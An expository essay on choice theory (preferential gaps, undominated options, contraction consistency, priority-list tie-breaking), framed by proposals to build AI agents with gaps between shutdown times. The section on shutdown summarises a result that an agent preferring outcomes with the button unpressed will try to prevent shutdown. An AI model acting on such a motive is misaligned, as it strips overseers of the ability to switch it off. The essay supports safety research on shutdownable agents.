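# Fixed rules for choosing among undominated options, and when they amount to complete preferences

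## Preferences with gaps and the options that nothing beats

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Standard decision theory rules them out by assuming that, given any two options, an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Without that assumption, an agent can eliminate every option to which it prefers another available option and still have several left, with no preference among them. Something other than preference, such as a coin flip, a habit or a priority list, then has to determine its choice.

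When a fixed rule chooses among the undominated options, an agent with gaps in its preferences can look much like an agent without any. Much of the question of how far this likeness goes has exact answers in choice theory. The question also matters in practice because some AI safety researchers want to build agents with gaps on purpose, hoping that such agents will let people switch them off.

The standard theory relies heavily on completeness, the assumption that an agent's preferences have no gaps. The theory's best-known result is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. As the essay *There are no coherence theorems* explains, the theorem allows us to describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of the four, so an agent with even one gap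 in its preferences cannot be described this way.

### Telling a gap from indifference

The notation x ≻ y means that the agent strictly prefers x to y. This section assumes only that the relation is transitive (if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z) and that the agent never prefers an option to itself. The agent need not rank every pair. If neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x holds, the agent may be indifferent, or it may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no preference to act on.

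An example from Joseph Raz, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, separates indifference from a gap in preferences. A woman can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, a small raise in the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law, because the better-paid legal career beats the original one, which was exactly level with music. But many people in her position would still have no preference after the raise. In that case she has a gap between law and music rather than indifference, and a small improvement to one of them need not close it.

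The opposite happens with two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, a case from *There are no coherence theorems*. Hardly anyone prefers one pot to the other, but adding a bill to either pot, or removing one, creates a preference. Any such change, however small, turns indifference into a preference.

Mandler (2025) defines indifference and gaps using only strict preference. An agent is indifferent between x and y when they beat exactly the same options and exactly the same options beat them. An unranked pair that fails this test is a gap. The lawyer-clarinettist has a gap between ordinary law and music, because better-paid law beats ordinary law but not music. Mandler shows that, equivalently, a pair is a gap when swapping one option for the other can turn a harmless series of trades into one that leaves the agent worse off. The lawyer-clarinettist might swap better-paid law for music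 and then music for ordinary law, never acting against a preference, and end up with the lower salary.

The definition also shows why a single improvement in the small-improvement test can prove that there is a gap but can't rule one out. If the improvement fails to produce a preference, there must be a gap, because someone indifferent between the original options would prefer the improved one. But ten times the salary might well lead the musician to prefer law even if there was a gap between the original careers.

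According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at this test in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang later called it the Small Improvement Argument. Not everyone accepts what it seems to show about value. Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and we know too little to tell which. John Broome and others argue that "at least as good as" is vague, as "bald" is, and that its borderline cases are easily mistaken for gaps. Chang thinks the argument uncovers a fourth relation, parity, in which two things are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. These disputes about what is good matter less for an artificial agent whose designer sets out to give it a particular preference relation, gaps included, because the existence of those gaps does not depend on the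 worth of legal careers. Whether training can reliably produce such a relation is an empirical question.

### Undominated and optimal options

A menu is the finite set of options available in one choice. An option in a menu is undominated (also called "maximal") if the agent strictly prefers no other option in the menu to it. It is optimal if the agent likes it at least as much as every other option in the menu, meaning that in each comparison the agent either strictly prefers it or is indifferent.

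An optimal option is always undominated. If preferences are complete, an undominated option is also optimal, because it must beat or tie with each of its rivals. If preferences have gaps, an undominated option may not be optimal. Suppose a menu contains three careers: law, better-paid law, and music. Better-paid law beats law, but nothing beats better-paid law or music, so those two are undominated. Neither is optimal, because an optimal option must be at least as good as every other option on the menu, and there is a gap between these two.

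Gray's *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on the economist Amartya Sen's ideas, gives a starker menu with the same structure: save a human life, win a sum of money, or win a slightly larger sum. One may doubt that anyone should hesitate over this choice. Still, a person who could not rank saving the life against either prize would rank the larger prize above the smaller one, and a rule requiring her to choose an optimal option would leave her with nothing to choose.

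An agent who asks for an undominated option can always find one. The agent can start with any option on the menu and, whenever another option beats the current one, move to that option. Transitivity rules out returning to an earlier option, and the menu is finite, so the process must stop, and it can stop only at an option that nothing beats. The same process shows that every dominated option is beaten by some undominated option.

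Being unranked is not transitive. The woman has no preference between law and music, and none between music and better-paid law, yet she prefers better-paid law to law. So one cannot sort the options into classes of equals and then rank the classes, as one can when every unranked pair is a case of indifference.

### From a set of acceptable options to one pick

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging the options, which he called decisional inescapability. The woman with two job offers will take one of them or lose both. Her taking one shows neither that she preferred it nor that she was indifferent between the two.

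It helps to split the process into two steps. A decision rule takes a menu and the agent's preferences and returns the set of acceptable options. "Keep whatever is undominated" and "keep whatever is optimal" are both decision rules. A tie-breaking rule then takes that set and returns the one option that the agent chooses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this distinction in a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post about equipping a powerful AI with a shutdown button. The word "tie" is a bit misleading, since options separated by a gap are not equally preferred.

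*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) emphasizes a related distinction, between what an agent's preferences permit and what the agent does. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted it to choose the other option.

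Thornley mentions tie-breaking rules such as choosing at random among the acceptable options and sticking with an option one already has if it is among them. Call a rule a selector if it picks exactly one undominated option from each menu and depends only on the menu. Selectors are the strictest kind of fixed rule, and neither of Thornley's examples is one. Random choice can lead to different picks from the same menu, and sticking with what one has makes the pick depend on the agent's history as well as the menu. A person who always takes the undominated career that comes first in the alphabet is using a selector. She picks better-paid law over music today and will do so again next year.

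A linear order is a transitive ranking that strictly ranks every pair of different options, so it has no gaps or ties. A completion of an agent's preferences is a complete ranking that keeps all of the agent's strict preferences and fills in the gaps. It can fill a gap with a preference in either direction or, sometimes, with indifference.

Incomplete preferences usually have several completions, and transitive preferences always have at least one. For a finite set of options, we can build one by repeatedly removing an option that is undominated among those remaining and placing it next in a list. If the agent prefers x to y, then y stays dominated until x is removed, so x ends up higher in the list. The result is a linear order that respects every strict preference, though it also breaks any ties the agent had. Transitivity is sufficient but not necessary. Petersen reports a result of Walter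 Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a complete and transitive extension exists exactly when the preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

### Four trajectories

Take an AI agent that translates documents and that its operators will shut down either at noon or at six in the evening. A trajectory is a full course of events up to shutdown. There are two short ones and two long ones:

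- s1: the agent translates five documents and shuts down at noon.
- s2: it translates four documents and shuts down at noon.
- l1: it translates nine documents and shuts down at six.
- l2: it translates eight documents and shuts down at six.

The agent prefers s1 to s2 and l1 to l2, but it has a preferential gap between every short trajectory and every long one. Replacing s2 with s1, or l2 with l1, does not create a preference between short and long trajectories. The agent does not even prefer nine documents by evening to four by noon.

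The case for giving a machine preferences with gaps starts from a result of Thornley's, which Thorstad (2026) summarizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the shutdown button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Having no preference either way removes both motives. Indifference would do that too, but adding one more translated document to the longer trajectory would be enough to bring the motive back, whereas a gap can survive the addition. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

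The agent still has to choose when the menu includes both s1 and l1. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that penalizes repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which pushes them to choose between lengths at random. Suppose instead that the agent uses a selector. The four trajectories form fifteen menus, counting those with a single option. Six of these menus have only one undominated option, so the agent's preferences determine the choice. In each of the other nine, one short and one long trajectory are undominated and the selector may take either, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible selectors. Only six linear orders keep s1 above s2 and l1 above l2, three with s1 at the top and three with l1 at the top.

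Some of the 512 selectors make the same picks as an agent with a complete ranking. For example, an agent might always take the best short trajectory on the menu, and take the best long one only when there are no short ones. On all fifteen menus, it would pick the same option as an agent that ranks s1 first, s2 second, l1 third and l2 last, and that therefore strictly prefers early shutdown.

Other selectors match no ranking. Suppose the agent picks l2 from a menu of s1 and l2, and s2 from a menu of s2 and l1. Both picks are permitted because there is a gap between the options in each menu. But the agent prefers s1 to s2 and l1 to l2, so its choices form a cycle: l2 over s1, s1 over s2, s2 over l1, and l1 over l2. No linear order can produce this cycle, so the agent's choices still show some trace of the gaps.

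In both cases, the agent's preferences still have a gap between every short trajectory and every long one, because the selector uses the preferences without changing them. In the first case, though, a complete ranking could produce the same behaviour, and the designer wanted the gaps for their effect on behaviour. Whether the gaps still have that effect depends on the selector, and a theorem about complete rankings separates the selectors that preserve it from those that don't.

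## Why a consistent fixed choice maximizes a complete ranking

A single condition relating a selector's picks from different menus determines whether a complete ranking could have produced them.

### Contraction consistency

A diner picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and lasagne. The waiter then tells her that the lasagne has run out. If she now switches to chicken, losing a dish she was not going to eat has changed her choice. A selector is contraction consistent if, whenever it picks an option from a menu, it still picks that option however many of the other options are removed.

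In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) traces the condition to a postulate of Herman Chernoff's, with a precursor in John Nash's work, and notes that Sen called it property α. Many economists know it as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The cyclic selector from the translation example cannot satisfy this condition. It picks l2 from the menu of s1 and l2, and s2 from the menu of s2 and l1. When all four trajectories are available, only s1 and l1 are undominated, so it must pick one of them. If it picks s1, the condition requires it to pick s1 when only s1 and l2 remain, but there it picks l2. If it picks l1, the condition requires it to pick l1 when only s2 and l1 remain, but there it picks s2.

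People sometimes break the condition for good reasons. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, discuss Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely takes nothing rather than the last apple in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. They also quote a story from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak. When he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, both of which he detests, he switches to steak, because only good restaurants serve such things.

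The larger menu changes what it means to take an apple, and it changes what the man believes about the steak. One can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. But the finer the descriptions, the fewer options appear on more than one menu, and the less the condition rules out. The designer of an artificial agent has some control over this, because they can decide which descriptions the selector receives.

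### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent has transitive strict preferences over a set of options, and a selector picks one undominated option from every finite menu of those options. The selector is contraction consistent if and only if some linear order preserves all of the agent's strict preferences and ranks the selector's pick first on every menu.

A selector of this kind is consistent, because the top option in a menu is still at the top after some of the options below it are removed.

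For the other direction, we construct the linear order from the selector's picks. We write x > y if the selector picks x from the menu that contains only x and y. The selector picks exactly one option from each pair, so this relation ranks every two different options without ties.

The relation is also transitive. Suppose that x > y and y > z, and consider the menu of all three options. By contraction consistency, if the selector picks an option from this menu, it also picks that option from any smaller menu containing it. So it can't pick y, because it picks x from the menu of x and y, and it can't pick z, because it picks y from the menu of y and z. It therefore picks x from the three, and so also from the menu of x and z. Hence x > z.

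Next, take a menu of any size and call the selector's pick x. For every other option y on the menu, the pair of x and y is a smaller menu that still contains x. By contraction consistency the selector picks x from that pair, so x > y. Therefore x is the top option on the menu.

Finally, suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y. Then y is dominated on the menu {x, y}. A selector never picks a dominated option, so it picks x. This means x > y, so the linear order preserves the agent's strict preference.

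The ranking is complete because the rule must pick exactly one option from every pair, and each pick ranks that pair even if the agent has no preference between the two options. Contraction consistency makes these pairwise rankings transitive and ensures that the pick from a larger menu is the option ranked highest in it. The proof uses the agent's own preferences only in its last step, and only for menus of two. It follows that a contraction-consistent rule that never picks the worse option of a pair will never pick a dominated option from any menu.

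Suppose the woman choosing between careers would pick music over ordinary law, but better-paid law over music. If her selector is consistent, it ranks better-paid law first, music second and ordinary law third, so she must pick better-paid law when all three are available.

If there are finitely many options, we can number them by rank, giving the lowest a 1, the next a 2 and so on. The selector then always picks the available option with the highest number. These numbers are utilities only in the ordinal sense that higher is better. If the options are lotteries, the ranking may still violate the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a consistent selector need not behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

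### Counting the consistent selectors

Each consistent selector matches exactly one linear completion of the agent's preferences. Only one linear order can reproduce the selector's picks, because it must rank x above y exactly when the selector picks x from the pair of x and y. Different linear completions also give different selectors, since they disagree about at least one pair and so lead to different picks from it. There are therefore as many consistent selectors as linear completions.

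The count is simple if the options fall into separate groups, with a strict ranking inside each group and gaps everywhere else. A linear completion then interleaves the groups, as one might shuffle several piles of cards without disturbing the order within any pile. If the groups have n₁, n₂, … members, the number of ways to do this is

(n₁ + n₂ + …)! / (n₁! n₂! …).

The careers form one group of two (better-paid law and law) and one group of one (music), which gives 3!/(2! 1!) = 3 completions. The four trajectories form two groups of two, which gives 4!/(2! 2!) = 6 completions. The table lists these six and the trajectory each picks from each of the four menus that pair a short trajectory with a long one.

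| Linear order, best first | s1 or l1 | s1 or l2 | s2 or l1 | s2 or l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, l1, l2 | s1 | s1 | s2 | s2 |
| s1, l1, s2, l2 | s1 | s1 | l1 | s2 |
| s1, l1, l2, s2 | s1 | s1 | l1 | l2 |
| l1, s1, s2, l2 | l1 | s1 | l1 | s2 |
| l1, s1, l2, s2 | l1 | s1 | l1 | l2 |
| l1, l2, s1, s2 | l1 | l2 | l1 | l2 |

An agent using the order at the top of the table always takes a short trajectory if it can, and one using the order at the bottom always takes a long trajectory if it can. In the other four cases, the choice of length depends on the number of documents. For example, with the order s1, l1, s2, l2, the agent picks s2 over l2 but switches to the long trajectory if l1 replaces l2, even though the additional translated document does not create a preference between the short and long trajectories.

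The table also shows that few selectors satisfy contraction consistency. A selector can choose from the four mixed pairs in 2⁴ = 16 ways, but ten of these contain a cycle, so no consistent selector uses them. For each of the other six, contraction consistency determines the picks from the five larger menus, which could otherwise be made in 2⁵ = 32 ways. So 6 of the 512 selectors are consistent. With three short and three long trajectories, the formula gives 20 consistent selectors out of 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion.

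The formula does not apply if the agent has some preferences between the groups. If it also preferred l1 to s2, for example, the order s1, s2, l1, l2 would drop out because it puts s2 above l1, leaving five completions. Each additional preference can only reduce the number of completions.

Contraction consistency doesn't limit which undominated option can be picked from a single menu. To construct a consistent selector that picks a given undominated option x, list everything the agent prefers to x, then x, then everything else, following the agent's preferences within each part. The selector picks the highest-listed option on each menu. Since x is undominated on its menu, nothing listed before x is on that menu, so the selector picks x.

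Bossert and Suzumura present a related result known as Arrow's lemma. If the agent has no preference between any two options in a group, then any ranking of that group can be extended to a completion of the agent's preferences. But a designer cannot settle all the gaps independently. For example, if s1 is ranked below l2, then s2 must be ranked below l1.

### One condition under several names

The theorem combines two results that Tyson proves. The first is that a choice rule follows a linear order if and only if it picks a single option from every menu and satisfies a condition called strong expansion. The second is that strong expansion and contraction consistency are equivalent for rules that pick a single option. Both results concern choices alone, and the last step of the proof above connects them to the preferences the agent already has.

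Strong expansion applies to rules that may accept several options. It says that when a menu grows, if at least one option acceptable on the large menu was already on the small one, then everything acceptable on the small menu must be acceptable on the large one too. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, write that theorists typically see it as the strongest non-trivial condition on growing menus. For a rule that accepts exactly one option from each menu, strong expansion means that if the pick from the large menu is on the small menu, it is also the pick from the small menu, which is contraction consistency.

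Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, which he introduced in 1938 for consumer choice, is also equivalent to contraction consistency here. For single picks, it requires that an agent who takes x when y is available never takes y when x is available. If a selector violates the axiom, it picks x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contain both options. Contraction consistency would require it to pick both x and y from the pair, which is impossible for a single pick. Conversely, if a selector violates contraction consistency, it picks x from a large menu and another option y from a smaller menu drawn from it that still contains x, which violates the weak axiom.

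Sen's property γ is a consistency axiom outside this group. It requires only that an option picked from each of two menus also be picked from the two combined. Suppose a selector picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z}, and x from all three. It satisfies γ because no option wins two of the pairs, but its pairwise picks form a cycle.

Arrow published the central results in 1959, for choices from every finite menu, and Sen extended them in 1971. *Choice Functions*, which draws partly on Hervé Moulin's 1985 survey of the axioms, is a collection of proofs written for Isabelle, a program that checks every step. It proves that the Chernoff condition is equivalent to Sen's α and that choice by a linear order satisfies it. It also proves that the weak axiom implies a stronger one, which rules out longer cycles, for any rule that chooses at least one option from every non-empty menu.

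### If the agent keeps every undominated option

The theorem fails for rules that may return several options. The simplest such rule keeps every undominated option, and it satisfies contraction consistency: if nothing on a large menu beats an option, nothing on a smaller menu does either. But if the agent's preferences have gaps, no complete ranking, even one with ties, has these sets of undominated options as its top sets.

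No complete ranking matches the woman's choices, because being unranked is not transitive. Such a ranking would have to place music level with both ordinary law and better-paid law. The two law careers would then be level with each other, but she rejects ordinary law when better-paid law is available.

Strong expansion fails here, although contraction consistency holds. Law and music are both acceptable when they are the only options. When better-paid law is added, music stays acceptable but law does not. Tyson shows that a rule keeps exactly the undominated options of some transitive strict preference relation if and only if it satisfies contraction consistency and two expansion conditions weaker than strong expansion. So an agent that kept all its undominated options could reveal gaps in its preferences while being consistent in Sen's sense. Its choices would stop revealing those gaps only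 once something reduced each set of undominated options to a single option.

If completions may contain ties, a selector can violate contraction consistency and still maximize a complete ranking. Suppose the translating agent picks s1 from the menu of s1 and l1, but picks l1 when s2 is also on the menu. No linear order fits these picks, but they are among the best options under a ranking that ties s1 and l1 at the top and puts s2 and l2 below them. The agent breaks the tie differently on different menus.

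If completions can have ties, 38 of the 512 selectors, including the six consistent ones, always pick one of the best options according to some completion. Linear orders remain special because they determine every pick, whereas a ranking with ties needs another rule to choose among tied options.

Economists studying observed choices also have to ask whether a pick is the only best option or one of several. In *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) contrast a tradition starting from Marcel Richter, in which the observer knows every option the agent would accept, with one starting from Sydney Afriat, in which the observer sees only one of possibly several acceptable options. They note that, without a further restriction, the second approach could explain any behaviour by assuming the agent is indifferent between all options. The translating agent's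 strict preferences provide that restriction, because a completion cannot rank s1 and s2 as equal.

### Menus that the agent never faces

The proof used the selector's picks from every pair and every set of three options. If some of these menus never come up, contraction consistency can hold merely because there are no picks to compare.

Suppose the woman also considers teaching, has gaps between all three careers, and only ever receives two offers at a time. She picks law over music, music over teaching, and teaching over law. Her picks form a cycle, so no ranking fits them, but they trivially satisfy contraction consistency because none of the three menus contains another. If she were also offered all three careers at once, she would violate contraction consistency whichever one she picked, because she rejects each career in one of the pairs.

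Some menus are naturally missing in consumer choice, because consumers choose from budget sets, which contain every bundle of goods they can afford at given prices, and never from an arbitrary list of three bundles. As Bossert and Suzumura recount, Samuelson hoped that the weak axiom would be enough to found the theory of consumer choice, but he suspected that it would not rule out every cycle. Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that it rules them all out if there are only two goods, and David Gale showed in 1960 that it does not if there are three or more. Hendrik Houthakker had already supplied the stronger condition that the theory needed in 1950, which excludes cycles of any length.

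A condition of this stronger kind works for any collection of menus. Draw an arrow from x to a different option y if the agent strictly prefers x to y, or if the selector picks x from some menu that contains y. A linear order that keeps the agent's preferences and reproduces all the picks exists if and only if the arrows form no cycle. A linear order cannot contain a cycle, and *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri 2002) proves that, on a finite set, arrows without a cycle can be extended to a linear order. The selector's pick from each menu has an arrow to every other option on it, so this order ranks the pick highest on that menu.

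Both kinds of arrow are necessary. Suppose the translating agent only ever faces two menus, and picks l2 over s1 from one and s2 over l1 from the other. These picks give arrows from l2 to s1 and from s2 to l1, which form no cycle. The agent's preferences add arrows from s1 to s2 and from l1 to l2, and the four arrows together form a cycle. The picks alone fit a ranking such as l2, s1, s2, l1, but this ranking puts l2 above l1, which contradicts the agent's preferences.

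Nishimura and colleagues give Richter's version of the no-cycles result, which covers rules that may accept several options. His congruence axiom concerns chains of options from x to y in which each option was acceptable on a menu that also contained the next. If there is such a chain and y is acceptable on a menu containing x, then x must be acceptable there too. For rules that pick a single option, the axiom just rules out cycles.

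The proof used only pairs and triples to establish the ranking, so it still holds if the agent faces all of those, no matter which larger menus are missing. Even pairs are not always necessary. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, reports Campbell's 1994 result that a ranking still exists when the agent never faces a menu with fewer than some fixed number of options.

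With finitely many options and single picks, the ranking can be built one option at a time. The selector's pick from the full set ranks first, its pick from the rest ranks second, and so on until too few options remain to make a menu. Suppose the translating agent only faces menus of three or four trajectories, and it picks s1 from all four and l1 from the remaining three. Every menu that contains both s2 and l2 also contains a better trajectory, so the agent's picks fit two linear orders equally well. A ranking still exists, but selectors and completions no longer match one to one.

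The philosopher Hans Herzberger, whom Tyson quotes, called consistency that depends on missing menus "gerrymandered". He worried that such an agent could not extend its choices to the missing menus and stay consistent. This matters less if we know which menus the agent will meet, but the designer of a machine that will work in many settings seldom does. Other work on restricted menus does not assume that the ranking must be of individual options. Sauerwald, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Axiomatics of Restricted Choices by Linear Orders of Sets*, show that one can always construct a choice function from a linear order on sets of options, even in restricted settings where a relation between the options themselves may not be enough.

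### Whether a completion always exists

An agent can have a consistent selector on all finite menus only if its preferences have a linear completion. With finitely many options, a completion always exists, because one can build it by repeatedly taking an undominated option from those that remain and adding it to the end of a list. With infinitely many options, this procedure may never reach some of them.

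Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every transitive strict preference relation, on a set of any size, can be completed to a linear order. Bossert and Suzumura give a version of the proof that allows for indifference. The proof considers all the transitive strict relations that contain the agent's preferences. If some of these relations are nested, meaning that for any two of them, one contains the other, then their union is also a transitive strict relation. Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, then guarantees a maximal relation, one that cannot be extended further.

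The maximal relation must rank every pair. Suppose it left x and y unranked. One could then rank x and everything above it over y and everything below it. This would create no cycle, because a cycle would mean y was already above x. The result would be a larger transitive strict relation, which contradicts maximality.

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which allows one to select a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for selecting them. The general theorem therefore shows that a completion exists without describing how to find one. A designer can usually construct one, however. If the options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the designer can go through the pairs in turn, rank each one that is still unranked, and add whatever follows by transitivity. Every pair is ranked after finitely many steps, without the axiom. This method works for any options that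 have finite descriptions, including all trajectories that a computer can write down.

The restriction to finite menus is harder to remove. For example, an infinite menu could contain trajectories with the same shutdown time, on which the agent translates one document, two, or any larger number. If the agent always prefers to translate more, another trajectory dominates each one, so a selector has no undominated option to pick.

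## When a fixed tie-break order fails to be consistent

The easiest selector to build uses a tie-break order, a fixed priority list of all the options, such as an alphabetical list or one ordered by index number. The agent discards the dominated options on its menu and picks whichever remaining option comes first on the list. Its picks are often not contraction consistent, even though it uses the same list for every menu.

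Suppose the agent prefers x to y, z is unranked against both, and the list is y, z, x. The agent then makes these picks:

- From y and z it takes y, which comes earlier on the list.
- From x and z it takes z, for the same reason.
- From x and y it takes x, because it discards y before it consults the list.
- From x, y and z it again discards y, and then takes z, which comes before x.

Removing x from the menu of three changes the agent's pick from z to y, even though the agent would not have picked x. The picks from pairs also form a cycle, with x picked over y, y over z, and z over x.

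The woman who takes the alphabetically first undominated career can end up in this position because of a job's name. Her list was better-paid law, law, music, which causes no inconsistency. Suppose the firm instead advertises the same job as "well-paid law", so that her list becomes law, music, well-paid law. With all three offers, she rules out ordinary law, which the well-paid job dominates, and takes music. If the firm then withdraws the well-paid job, she switches to ordinary law, even though she had already passed over the job that was withdrawn.

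Removing a dominated option never changes the pick. Every option it dominated is also dominated by some option that remains, so the same options stay undominated. The pick can change only when an undominated option is removed, because options that only it dominated then become undominated.

### Which lists fail

Every violation of contraction consistency by a priority-list rule has the same structure as the example. The rule violates contraction consistency if and only if there are options x, y and z such that the agent prefers x to y, z is unranked against both, and the list puts y before z and z before x.

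The picks above show that any such triple causes a violation. To prove the converse, suppose the agent picks z from some menu containing y, but would pick y if only y and z were available. The agent does not prefer y to z, because z is undominated on the menu. So y and z are unranked, and y is earlier on the list.

The agent passed over y on the larger menu, so y must be dominated there by some undominated option x. This x is not z, because y and z are unranked. Since x and z are both undominated on that menu, they are unranked against each other, so the agent took z because it comes before x. The list therefore has y, z and x in that order, which is the triple described above.

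So if a list has no such triple, the pick from any menu also wins every pair with another option on that menu. Suppose the agent picked z from a menu and, after some other options were removed, picked w instead. Then both would win the pair of z and w, which is impossible. The rule is therefore contraction consistent, and by the theorem for consistent selectors it maximizes a linear completion of the agent's preferences. This completion ranks one option above another if the agent prefers it, or if the two are unranked and it comes earlier on the list.

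A list that respects the agent's preferences never puts y before x when the agent prefers x to y, so whichever option on a menu comes first on the list is undominated. The agent can therefore choose by the list alone, without first discarding dominated options, and its choices will be consistent.

A list can also contradict a preference without creating a cycle. If the list is y, x, z, the agent still picks x over y, and no option is listed between them, so its picks are the same as with the list x, y, z. Of the six possible lists of these three options, only y, z, x creates a cycle.

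The failure requires a gap between z and each of x and y. If the agent were indifferent between z and y, it would prefer x to z, and if it were indifferent between z and x, it would prefer z to y. An agent with complete preferences has no gaps, so it can break ties with any list and stay consistent.

Some other inconsistent selectors still maximize a ranking with ties, but if a list contains the triple, no complete ranking fits its picks. The ranking would have to put y at least level with z, and z at least level with x. That would put y at least level with x, but the agent prefers x to y.

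### How many lists are consistent

There are 24 ways to list the translating agent's four trajectories, two short (s1 and s2) and two long (l1 and l2). A list is inconsistent if s2 comes before s1 with a long trajectory between them, or if l2 comes before l1 with a short trajectory between them. We can therefore count the consistent lists from the positions of the short and long trajectories.

| Positions on the list | Consistent lists | Inconsistent lists | Linear order that the consistent lists produce |
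|---|---|---|---|
| s, s, l, l | 4 | 0 | s1, s2, l1, l2 |
| s, l, s, l | 1 | 3 | s1, l1, s2, l2 |
| s, l, l, s | 2 | 2 | s1, l1, l2, s2 |
| l, s, s, l | 2 | 2 | l1, s1, s2, l2 |
| l, s, l, s | 1 | 3 | l1, s1, l2, s2 |
| l, l, s, s | 4 | 0 | l1, l2, s1, s2 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | |

In the top row, for instance, nothing separates the two short trajectories or the two long ones, so either pair can be in the wrong order without effect. In the row below, both pairs are separated, so both must be in the right order. Altogether, 14 lists are consistent and 10 are not. The consistent lists together produce all six linear completions.

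Some of the inconsistent lists look harmless. Suppose a designer lists the less productive trajectory of each length first, then the more productive ones, which gives s2, l2, s1, l1. With all four trajectories available, the agent takes s1 and shuts down at noon. If l1 becomes unavailable, the agent takes l2 and runs until six, because l2 comes before s1 on the list. So losing a long trajectory that it was not going to take makes the agent shut down later.

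A list made without regard to the agent's preferences is less likely to be consistent when there are more options. In a consistent list, neighboring trajectories of the same length can appear in any order. But if trajectories of the other length separate them, the agent must prefer each one before the separation to each one after it. If the agent strictly ranks the trajectories within each length, then with three short and three long trajectories, 162 of the 720 possible lists are consistent, or 22.5 percent. With four of each, 2,710 of the 40,320 are, or about 7 percent.

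A designer can repair any list in advance by building a linear completion one undominated option at a time, as before, using the old list to choose which comes next. The new list respects every preference, so the rule that uses it is consistent. Starting from y, z, x, the designer gets z, x, y. This changes the agent's pick only on the menu of y and z, where it now takes z.

This repair uses the agent's own rule, but applies it once to the whole set of options instead of separately to each menu. The designer needs to either know all the options beforehand or define the list by a formula that respects the preferences. For example, the formula could sort trajectories by shutdown time, and then by number of translated documents, largest first. This works even for trajectories that nobody has written down yet.

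### Choosing from a shortlist

Economists have studied rules of this kind as models of human choice. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) defines a rational shortlist method, in which the decision maker uses one fixed relation to narrow the options to a shortlist and a second fixed relation to pick a single option from it. Neither relation has to be transitive. A priority-list rule is a special case in which the agent's preferences determine the shortlist and the list determines the final choice.

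In Manzini and Mariotti's opening example, an arbitrator must choose one of three allocations, a, b and c. Allocation c Pareto dominates a, meaning that c makes somebody better off than a does and nobody worse off. Pareto dominance ranks no other pair. The arbitrator considers a fairer than b, and b fairer than c, but turns to fairness only when Pareto dominance does not decide. The arbitrator therefore picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, and picks b from all three. These picks match the earlier ones, with c as x, a as y and b as z. Manzini and Mariotti call this procedure "an entirely reasonable way for the arbitrator to come to a decision".

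They wanted to explain the cycles people produce in experiments. In one experiment they cite, by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 64 percent of subjects chose in a cycle at least once among only three alternatives. Shortlists can produce such cycles, but this doesn't establish that the subjects were using them.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a rule picking one option from each menu is a rational shortlist method if and only if it satisfies Sen's property γ, the condition on combining two menus, and Weak WARP, a weaker version of Samuelson's weak axiom. For example, if a diner chooses steak when only steak and fish are available, and still chooses steak when a large selection of pizzas is added, then under Weak WARP she does not choose fish from a menu of steak, fish and only some of those pizzas.

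A priority-list agent satisfies both conditions. If it picks steak from the large menu, nothing there dominates steak, so steak is also undominated on every smaller menu that includes it. Since the agent picks steak over fish, either steak dominates fish or steak comes earlier on its list. If the agent picks steak from each of two menus, nothing on either menu dominates steak, and anything earlier on the list is dominated on its own menu and remains dominated when the menus are combined.

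The two conditions rule out some inconsistent behaviour. Manzini and Mariotti give the example of a commuter who takes route B when only A and B are open, and also when only B and C are open, but takes A when all three are open. No shortlist method can produce these choices, because neither relation can eliminate B. An agent using a shortlist method violates the weak axiom if and only if its picks from pairs contain a cycle, so testing a priority-list agent on pairs is enough to tell whether it is consistent. With 20 options, that means testing 190 pairs instead of more than a million menus.

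Manzini and Mariotti also point out that a shortlist method departs from ordinary rational choice only if the relation that creates the shortlist is incomplete. The priority-list rule therefore makes inconsistent choices because of gaps in the agent's preferences, even though the list itself is complete.

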